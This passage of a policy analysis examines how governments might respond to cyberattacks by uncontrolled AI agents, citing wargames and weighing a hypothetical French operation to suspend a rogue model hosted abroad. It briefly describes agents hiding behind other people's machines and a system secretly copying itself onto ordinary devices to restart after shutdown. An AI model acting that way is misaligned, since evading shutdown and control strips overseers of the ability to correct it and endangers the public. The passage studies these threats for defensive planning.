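These weaknesses are a reason to prepare early. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants played senior American officials facing a huge cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents. Many players thought the agents might have spread too far for any response to work well. They wanted backup systems, secure communications and a detailed plan in place before the crisis. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States build resilience, whatever the pace of AI progress.

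### Deciding whether to act

Waiting for consent can lead to deaths. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. A capable model attacking many hospitals at once could do that much harm far faster.

Acting on a mistake can also kill people. In the RAND exercises, players chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Agents can hide by working through other people's machines, as OpenAI's did, so France might cut off the customers of a data centre that the attackers had only hacked.

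The host government might also misread the operation, because an intrusion meant to suspend one model can look much like the start of an attack on the country's power supply. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that secret cyberattacks can leave a government unaware of how vulnerable it has become, so both sides may enter a conflict expecting to win. France could reduce this danger by telling the host which machines it was targeting and why, though the company might then move the model. The United States and China could send such a message through their new channel for AI incidents.

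Even if an operation succeeds, its effects may not last, because the company could restart the model from a copy. Gruetzemacher worries that a sufficiently capable system could hide copies of itself on ordinary people's devices and restart once the authorities relaxed. France should therefore expect to gain days or weeks, and should have repair teams ready to work during that time.

The case for disruption is strongest when patients are dying despite the best available defence, several independent sources of evidence point to the same machines, and France can suspend the model without damaging anything else. If the attacks only involve stealing records, France has time to strengthen its defences and keep pressing the host government.
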